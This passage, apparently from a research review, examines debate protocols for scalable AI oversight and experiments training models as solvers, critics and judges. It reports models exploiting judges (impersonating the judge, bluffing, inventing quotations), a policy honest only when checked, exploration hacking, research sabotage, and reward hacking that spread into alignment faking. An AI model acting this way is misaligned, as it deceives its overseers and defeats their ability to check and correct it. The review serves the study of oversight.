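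Beth Barnes, who had reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the technical work. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original report. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she had wanted a way for the judge to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones and still accept the honest ones. Irving agreed, and he and Brown-Cohen had already said they didn't know whether most questions have stable arguments.

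Barnes's objection is persuasive because the rules leave out the very arguments that caused trouble in her experiments. But she acknowledged that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

### Checking one paper at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li et al., October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that covers the same kinds of questions without the betting. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a sub-claim at random for her to defend next.

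In their example, Alice has written a research paper and has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. The judge will accept the assumption if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the assumption fails this test, no more than half of them really do, so she has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. These are all among her two thirds. If Bob picks one of those at random, the chance that she has misreported it is at least

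$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Bob doesn't need to know which papers she has lied about, or be able to judge any of them.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. One misreported paper would reverse the result, and a random check would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses the debate even if her count is correct. Nobody has to read a paper to check the objection, because it depends only on the numbers she gave.

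The table shows how quickly a larger majority makes lying riskier when there are 99 papers.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest she has misreported if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |

For rules other than a majority vote, the protocol uses a measure called *fractional block sensitivity*. Give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight over all the sub-claims:

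$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every such set } B.$$

With 66 of 99 papers, Alice would have to be wrong about 17 to change the result, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the weights total about 3.9. This is the $\rho$ in the definition of stability.

Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her lies would change it, so the sub-claims she lied about have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

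Bob uses the weights to choose what to check. Suppose the assumption also requires one measurement to be accurate. An error in that measurement alone would change the conclusion, so it gets a weight of 1, and the total weight rises to about 4.9. Bob then checks the measurement about 20% of the time and any given paper about 1% of the time.

### Three levels deep

A claim about one paper may itself depend on many pieces of evidence, and each of those may depend on others. Suppose an argument has three levels, with 99 sub-claims at each split and $\rho = 4$ throughout. If Alice's answer is false, Bob's first pick lands on a lie at least a quarter of the time. She then has to support that lie with another split, which must contain lies too. The chance that all three picks land on lies is at least

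$$\left(\frac14\right)^3 = \frac{1}{64}.$$

The judge rules on the last claim, so a dishonest Alice loses at least one run in 64 on average. An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim never loses, so her chance of losing each run is at least 1/64 lower.

After 191 runs, the chance of catching a false answer at least once is about 95%. The full argument has $99^3$, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom, and the judge has ruled on at most 191 of them. If Alice could rely on 50 papers out of 99 at every level, reaching 95% might take about 370,000 runs.

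The number of runs still grows exponentially with depth. With ten levels and $\rho = 4$, reaching 95% could take about three million runs. With stronger evidence, such as 80 of 99 sub-claims being true at every split, about 39,000 runs would be enough.

The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice makes no mistakes. If she got 1% of the final claims wrong and had to pass every one of 191 runs, she would fail about 85% of the time. Developers could compare how often systems fail instead of requiring a perfect record, but distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 1/64 (about 1.6%) would take thousands of runs. The earlier difficulty with longer honest arguments also remains, since at four levels the guaranteed chance of catching a liar is only 0.4% per run.

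### From average honesty to honesty on every question

In prover-estimator debate, honesty is part of a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy and the other (Bob) then chooses the best reply. Bob has a reply that beats each of Alice's dishonest strategies, but he may need a different reply for each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. If he falls behind, her lies may earn a reward until he catches up.

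In the new protocol, Bob's method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy. He works out the weights from the split in front of him and uses them to pick at random. Li and colleagues describe following the protocol honestly as a dominant strategy for both players. An honest Alice wins whatever Bob does. Bob could sometimes do better if he knew where a lie was, but he has little to gain because, with enough runs, his random picks catch almost every false answer. Li and colleagues therefore expect training to be more stable.

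The earlier guarantee also holds only on average over a set of questions, so Alice could still do well by lying on a small share of them. The new guarantee holds for each question separately, which matters because training can reinforce lying on even those few questions.

The new protocol also works when Alice is much more capable than Bob. The bound of $1/\rho$ for each pick holds for every strategy Alice could use, and Bob only has to understand the structure of her argument. But she must not be able to predict his random picks, and two things have to be right without his help.

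First, each split must be valid, meaning that correct answers to the sub-claims give the correct answer to the claim. The protocol assumes that people can easily verify this. If Alice listed 99 papers and left out 200 that disagreed with her, she could report on all 99 truthfully and still reach a false conclusion, unless somebody noticed the omission.

Second, the judge must be right about the final claims. Another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always found gloomy claims improbable, which Alice could exploit because she writes the sub-claims. Irving answered that if people are systematically biased, even examining the whole argument could give the wrong result, regardless of the debate rules. He was especially concerned about using such methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to believe that new safety schemes will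 work.

### Why cleverer rules can't need far fewer checks

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose every split in an argument of depth $d$ has a fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$. Any method that distinguishes true answers from false ones with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ then needs at least

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

human judgements. For the three-level argument and an error rate of 5%, this is 58, while the new protocol uses at most 191. Both numbers grow in proportion to $\rho^d$, so better rules could reduce the work by a constant factor but not change how it grows.

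The proof assumes that Bob is honest and works with the judge, that they see the whole argument at once, and that they can question Alice as much as they like. Even so, if they make too few checks, there is always some set of final claims that they rarely look at and where Alice's lies would reverse the conclusion. The bound counts the judgements that Bob looks up as well as the judge's own, so it also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge rules only once but the challenger has to redo the whole task.

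The bound treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning the checker can ask for a judgement but can't see how people reach it. The earlier method for checking sums avoids this kind of limit by using the formula itself. Li and colleagues think doing the same with human judgement is implausible, because it would more or less require reading the code behind it. They hope some milder departure from the black-box assumption will allow better rules.

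*How to Avoid Debate* starts from a similar limit and drops the second debater. It cites a proof that no single-prover method can efficiently check every calculation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the box being right, the verifier has to check them all. Its own method works when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the answers were wrong. Li and colleagues show that this robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. *How to Avoid Debate* needs a stricter set-up, in which the whole calculation is fixed in advance, but it avoids the exponential growth with depth.

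### Questions without a stable argument

Both papers defend their restriction by arguing that human judgement is unreliable, so people shouldn't put much trust in a conclusion that would change because of one or two doubtful judgements out of hundreds. This argument is reasonable for a review of the medical literature, where each study adds some evidence and none is decisive.

Mathematical proofs are different, because one wrong step can make the whole proof invalid. Suppose Alice keeps splitting a 1,024-step proof in half until one step is left after ten rounds. Each split has $\rho = 2$, which looks very stable, but over ten rounds these factors multiply to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Bob is no more likely to find a single wrong step than if he had picked a step at random from the whole proof, and the lower bound rules out any large improvement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof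 checker verify the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. This works if somebody can separate out the mathematical parts and state them formally.

Like a proof, a claim that a program has no security flaws is false if any part has a flaw. Tests that each cover many parts can make the argument more stable, as in the code review example. They help less against someone who has hidden a flaw that appears only for one unusual input, because the program would pass almost every test.

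Other questions may lack independent evidence. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, researcher Jacob Pfau proposed testing debates on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't, and a dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence for that.

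Some knowledge may not break down into claims that people can judge. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate a language without example translations. It may translate a sentence correctly but have no short, stable argument that would convince someone who doesn't speak the language. She also points to long arguments in which an expert can quickly tell which part is wrong, but a layperson would need every step. An honest expert could defend such an argument, but if it is unstable when written out for the judge, both protocols may reject it.

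## What has happened when models were trained or judged in debates?

The first experiments on debate mostly tested whether it helps a judge, not how training affects the debaters. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had debaters reveal information about an image, which helped a limited judge classify it. Later researchers used questions about short stories. In the setup described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could quote from it to a judge who hadn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, debates helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, debates between models helped judges who lacked information the debaters had, but results were more mixed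 when everyone had the same information. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train debaters that did not significantly raise judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can stop a model from exploiting the judge that sets its reward. They trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in an American school mathematics competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below 67% but soon overtook the judge.

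In the simplest version, the model acts as a solver. It writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. In the debate version, the same model also acts as a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If the solver wins a share $r$ of the votes, it earns $r$ and the critic earns $1-r$. In both versions, the researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they also trained a solver by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewarding it when its final answer matched the true one.

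On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with the true answers. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). This estimate comes from three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

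The difference was larger after the peak. Accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training with a critic, but fell without one even as the reward kept rising. This would matter a great deal to a developer who has no true answers to check against and so can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. A judge can have fairly high accuracy even when its verdicts are useless. If 74% of solutions are correct and a judge accepts 90% of all solutions at random, it is right about 69% of the time, but the correlation is zero. Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily as the solver learned to get wrong answers accepted, but with one it stayed stable for much longer.

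Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in its comments. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same tricks.

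Part of this difference may come from slower learning. To keep the debate version stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly takes longer to discover how to fool a judge. However, when the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, neither seemed to improve much after about 40% of training. Play had apparently stabilized, without the cycle Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies.

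### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic's reward doesn't require honesty. When a solution is correct, an honest critic would say so and earn almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and told others to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Both kinds ended up behaving alike. They often conceded early in training but rarely did later. They pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real.

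In a post with the same title as the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Developers would deploy the model to write solutions and discard everything after its first answer, so only that answer has to be correct. But the same model is trained both to write solutions and to criticise them, so the deployed model has also practised misleading a judge.

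The critic can also learn to win even when the solution is correct. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge found persuasive, and won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins against correct and incorrect solutions alike, the solver earns the same reward for both, so the reward no longer favors correct solutions. The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any critique.

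The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and taking reward away from critics that went over. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws.

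Another experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic, rewarding it for leading the judge to the right verdict, but it improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect itself, it learned to do this reasonably well. So the model could learn to tell whether a solution was correct more easily than it could learn to convince this judge.

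Tricks that work on a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while the solver that learned from the judge showed a smaller gap in reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same trick can fool a judge on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. This fits the earlier multiplication experiment, in which an error that the verifier accepted on every problem did far more damage than errors specific to one problem.

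### Weaker judges and bad instructions

To widen the capability gap, the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. The solver exploited this weaker judge fastest without a critic and more slowly with one. Adding a third turn, in which the solver answered the critique, kept the judge reliable for longest and gave the best accuracy, nearly matching that of the stronger judge with a critic. The third turn made no difference with the stronger judge.

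The debates got worse. With the weakened judge, critics mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. In the third turn, the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after three turns than after two. An extra turn can therefore make up for some weakness in a judge, but both judges were versions of the same small model, so the test covers only a narrow range of gaps in ability.

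Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs, with and without a critic. In another run, with the weakened judge, they told both players to mislead. The solver still became about as accurate as usual, although the critic kept inventing errors and the judge became less reliable.

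Correct solutions apparently earned enough extra reward to outweigh the instruction. The researchers call this a fairly mild test and leave for later work the misbehaviour that a model learns in training. A learned habit could be harder to remove than an instruction, especially if the model hides it well enough to keep earning rewards.

### Why other training runs went differently

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics. The solver became more accurate too, but the critic learned to win with harsh, baseless critiques. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

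A solver can keep improving under such a judge because the judge may still accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a critic's bluster leads the judge to accept only 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a difference of 30 points (the figures are invented). Suppose a second judge, working without a critic, has been fooled by the solver and accepts 95% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones, a difference of only 5 points. If three quarters of solutions are correct, the second judge is right about 74% of the time and the first about 53%, but the second rewards the solver much less for being correct. Critics that exploit the judge may therefore do less harm to the solver's training than solvers that exploit the judge.

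Several differences in the set-up may explain why the judge held up better in the DeepMind experiment:

- Wells and colleagues' main judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, much weaker than the 30-billion-parameter debaters. With a stronger judge, the same problem developed more slowly.
- Their critics could write several hundred words and, in the four-turn version, had the last word.
- Their model could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why they restricted its reasoning, which made it artificially weak.

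The DeepMind tests support the first two explanations, because critics bluffed more when the judge was weakened and dominated when they had unlimited space. But Wells and colleagues' published curves come from a single random seed, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

Guan and Hou had a more basic problem when they trained models under the prover-estimator rules. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long texts. A commercial model judged the last sub-claim in each debate, and the estimator learned directly from its verdicts, which should have been easier than learning from bets against the prover.

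Training barely changed the prover's policy, and the prover's average reward was mostly zero or below. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%, and the prover's sub-claims were mostly unrelated to the claim they were meant to support. These results look more like a failure to learn than like models settling into degenerate strategies, which is how Guan and Hou describe them.

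The result is weak evidence about whether honesty is an equilibrium under those rules. Training can find such an equilibrium only if the models already play well enough for better moves to earn visibly higher rewards. The DeepMind model could solve and criticise many problems from the start, while the small Llama models couldn't reliably split a claim into relevant parts. Guan and Hou don't think their result refutes the rules either. They suggest teaching the estimator to give accurate probabilities and checking that the prover's sub-claims make sense before training the two together.

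Evidence also conflicts on whether the critic needs training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a way to imitate training with less compute by generating up to 20 attempts and selecting those that do best with the judge. On ten programming questions, stronger selection without a critic made the solver win more often but become less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and selecting for better critiques brought no significant further gain. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than no critic. The results may differ because a long training run gives the solver more opportunity to find an untrained critic's weaknesses than selecting from 20 attempts does.

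### When a critic helps a judge

Other experiments leave the debaters untrained and measure only the judge's performance. They can't show what training would do, but they can test whether debate gives a judge better information for deciding what to reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for its own answer. In the debates, the critic was free to agree with the answer. The study scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

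| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points instead of 14.0. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

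Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges checked answers much less often once a critic had spoken. The researchers point out that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In a later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they added mathematics and described the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

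As the capability gap between critic and judge grows, the critic has more to tell the judge, but the judge may be less able to check it. In the DeepMind experiment, the weakened judge was easily swayed by critics that made things up.

People may respond to debate differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

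The results for model judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Several of the larger models started far above the human judges and had less room to improve.

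In other tests, the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%, but some other models hardly changed. These tests may not show how models correct their own mistakes, because a model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may be following instructions rather than failing to understand the debate.

In October 2025, Carro and others reported that models persuade better when they argue for what they believe. If this held throughout training, sincere arguments would earn more reward than insincere ones. But the questions were subjective, so the study didn't test whether models persuade better when they argue for the truth, and a model can sincerely argue for something false. Training that rewards a model for winning from either side could also teach it to argue equally well for claims it doesn't believe.

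Human judges have weaknesses that such training could exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular bias by making them longer, adding jargon, using logical fallacies or repeating an early claim to anchor the reader's opinion. The altered side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Among 369 participants, the changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

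The experiment probably overstates how well these techniques work in general. The researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one model judge, and they left the other side's arguments unchanged, so the opponent could not point out fallacies. The result still shows that a debater can win more often without giving better evidence. Honest debaters could use the same techniques, so this doesn't mean that dishonest debaters have an advantage. Training would reward both sides for learning them.

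### When training misses the honest strategy

The theorems about debate show that honesty wins when both players use their best strategies, but models still have to discover those strategies from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They assume that the debaters don't know in advance how the judge will respond to each argument, and that after each debate they learn only the verdict, never whether it was true.

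In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly. The proposer gives an answer and supports it with one of two arguments. One argument is decisive and leads the judge to the true answer whatever the opponent says. If the proposer uses the other argument, the judge adopts whichever answer the opponent gives. The proposer doesn't know which argument is decisive or which answer is true. An honest winning strategy exists, because giving the true answer with the decisive argument never loses.

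Suppose the proposer picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while it wins, and tries another combination after each loss. If the opponent happens to agree with whatever the proposer says, the proposer wins every round and never changes its first choice. That choice has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false answer with the weak argument, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, however long training lasts. If the opponent always disagrees, the proposer loses with every combination except the honest one, which it finds after an average of 1.5 losses.

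An opponent that plans only for the worst case has no reason to disagree. Against a perfect proposer it loses every round whatever it does, so every strategy looks equally good. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose judging each player by its *regret*, which here counts only the rounds it lost but could have won. They prove that

$$\text{wrong answers} \le \text{proposer's regret} + \text{opponent's regret}.$$

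If both players keep their regret low, the proposer must learn to answer correctly. Ordinary training avoids the worst of the problem because it rewards the opponent for every round it wins. But the opponent has to try disagreeing before training can reinforce disagreement, and a model that starts out agreeable may rarely try.

Low regret is not always achievable. In another constructed example, opposed players who each minimise their worst-case regret can still get half of the answers wrong, while two players who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. In their model, however, cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer. If developers could give models that goal, they would have less need for debate, and systems with other goals could cooperate to deceive the judge. Brown-Cohen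 and Kenton likewise warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win.

### What a few wrong verdicts can do

Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who is sometimes wrong. In one of their examples, every question has the same yes-or-no answer, and only four debates are possible on each question. A sound judge gives the true answer after three of them and the false answer after the fourth, but the debaters don't know which debate leads to the false answer. They can still learn the true answer from which verdict is more common, and they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face.

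Now suppose the judge also gives the false answer on a random third of the questions, whatever the debaters say. If the debaters pick a debate at random, the verdict is true with probability

$$\frac23 \times \frac34 = \frac12,$$

so it tells them nothing. Over 3,000 questions, the judge errs on about 1,000, and the debaters can expect at least 1,500 mistakes, no better than guessing.

Wrong verdicts can do more damage in harder learning problems. Let $d$ be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can be forced to make even with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which $k$ wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. They also give a method that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average. When a learner sees labels instead of verdicts on debates, $k$ wrong labels add only about $k$ mistakes, plus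 a smaller term.

This bound holds even though the debaters cooperate, so it doesn't depend on anyone trying to deceive the judge. It applies only to problems that the researchers designed to be difficult, and it allows wrong verdicts to occur where they do the most harm. In the DeepMind experiment, accuracy rose even though the judge made many mistakes. The theorem shows that a low error rate can't guarantee good learning, but it doesn't predict how much damage errors will do in practice.

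A debater that tries to deceive has a reason to look for questions the judge gets wrong. As Carro and colleagues explain, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed in theory that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who gets at most a small share of questions wrong, though no one knows which ones. It proposes letting the challenger tamper with some of the judge's answers. The claimant then needs an argument that holds up despite a few wrong answers, which also protects against the judge's own mistakes if they don't exceed the number the rules allow for.

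Voudouris and colleagues suggest using diverse juries. If a misleading argument has a 40% chance of fooling each juror, independently of the others, it has only about a 25% chance of fooling a majority of 11 jurors. If all the jurors have the same blind spot, adding more makes no difference, and a debater in training can learn to exploit it.

Carro and colleagues' experiments partly support this idea. When groups of people voted after reading a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Increasing panels of model judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models discussed the debate after reading it, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven copies of one model went from 51% to 48%. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers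 more often than wrong ones.

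## Does behaviour required under checking persist where nothing is checked?

The incentives described so far change a reward, but developers usually go on to use the trained system where nobody computes one. A system shows honest *conduct* under reward if it tells the truth while a verifier scores its answers, and it has an honest *disposition* if it tells the truth whether or not anyone scores them. Kenton and colleagues' solver showed only honest conduct when it learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, because it was receiving a reward for correct answers at the time.

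### Two policies with the same reward

Suppose a verifier catches every false answer during training, and every training question carries a 2025 date. One policy is always honest. Another is honest about questions dated 2025 but tells customers whatever will close a sale from 2026 onwards. Both policies give the same answers in training, so they earn the same reward, which is more than a policy that lied in training would earn. Neither a larger penalty nor a more accurate verifier would make the always-honest policy earn more than the other.

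To behave differently when unchecked, a system needs some way to tell checked questions from unchecked ones. If they look identical to the system, it has to treat them identically, which is why unannounced random audits work. A more capable system can notice fainter differences, so it may be able to tell when it is being scored even if the verifier never makes a mistake.

Since the reward doesn't favour either policy, the outcome depends on the starting model and on how much training on some questions affects behaviour on others. Sometimes the effect is small. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that had to build an arithmetic expression from given numbers and could cheat by tampering with the test. The training prompts included a sentence encouraging them to exploit this loophole, and they did so almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating nearly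 disappeared. Honest conduct could depend on a cue in the same way.

The order of training can matter too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, had a model decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. If it doesn't follow, the honest answer is "no", which earns a reward only with a correct list of everything that does follow. A false "yes", or bluff, always earns a reward. At the start, the model's lists were correct 66% of the time, and the researchers set the rewards so that an honest attempt earned 0.92 times as much as a bluff on average. Models trained on these rewards from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest answers, and none was more than 47% honest after 160 steps. Models first trained with no reward for bluffing, then switched to these rewards, stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

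The first phase had raised those models' success rate to 77%, so an honest attempt now earned about 0.92 × 0.77/0.66, or 1.07, times as much as a bluff. Their continued honesty therefore doesn't show that a good habit can survive a bad incentive. The checker also kept running throughout, so the experiment doesn't test what happens without one. In an easier version of the task, a simple statistical model could still recover the right answer from the activations of a model whose honesty had collapsed, so training had changed that model's answers without erasing its information about the right one.

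### Checking that never stops

Developers can avoid relying on an honest disposition by continuing to check and train the system after they put it to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build this into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The argument makes four claims:

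1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past a somewhat higher level, $\varepsilon$.
4. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

The first two claims concern behaviour in training. They require debate rules that defeat obfuscated arguments. For this, Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, which assumes that arguments are stable. The claims also require human judges who don't make large systematic errors. Developers also need evidence that the system isn't *exploration hacking*, which means deliberately avoiding high-reward strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never try a good counterargument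 that it doesn't want people to learn about. The researchers list several ideas for detecting exploration hacking but don't yet know how to rule it out.

The third claim is that the system stays honest in deployment. Developers use debate to assess every answer and action, and they retrain the system every $k$ steps with the same reward as before. If the system starts lying after release, it loses reward and the next update pushes it back towards honesty. Continued training doesn't have to create an honest disposition, because the system is still rewarded for honesty throughout deployment.

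It can still do harm between updates. If $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most proportional to

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T.$$

Dividing by $T$ gives an average loss per decision of $\rho k/\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon'$. The first term shrinks over time as training corrects the system, but the second remains because more training can't remove mistakes that the debate fails to catch. If a single decision could be catastrophic, $\rho$ makes the bound too large to be reassuring, so the argument applies only to uses where serious damage would take many bad actions.

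A low average error rate isn't enough to support the fourth claim. Suppose each run contains 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions (all invented figures). The average run has only ten bad actions, but a system could have the same average by taking 50 in one run out of five and none in the rest. Developers therefore need to limit the errors in each run. Buhl and colleagues add a separate check: the paper must survive several debates before anyone uses it. They acknowledge that this could miss a paper whose statements are all true but misleading, and that the argument as a whole isn't strong with current techniques.

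### When reward hacking spreads

What a model learns under one reward can affect its behaviour on tasks that the reward never covered. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming tasks whose tests they could exploit. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to cheat and then also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour didn't develop.

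Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. A correct program would fail these tests, but a program that quit before they ran would pass. The prompts hinted at such shortcuts. By the end of training, the models that had learned to use the shortcuts used them nearly every time.

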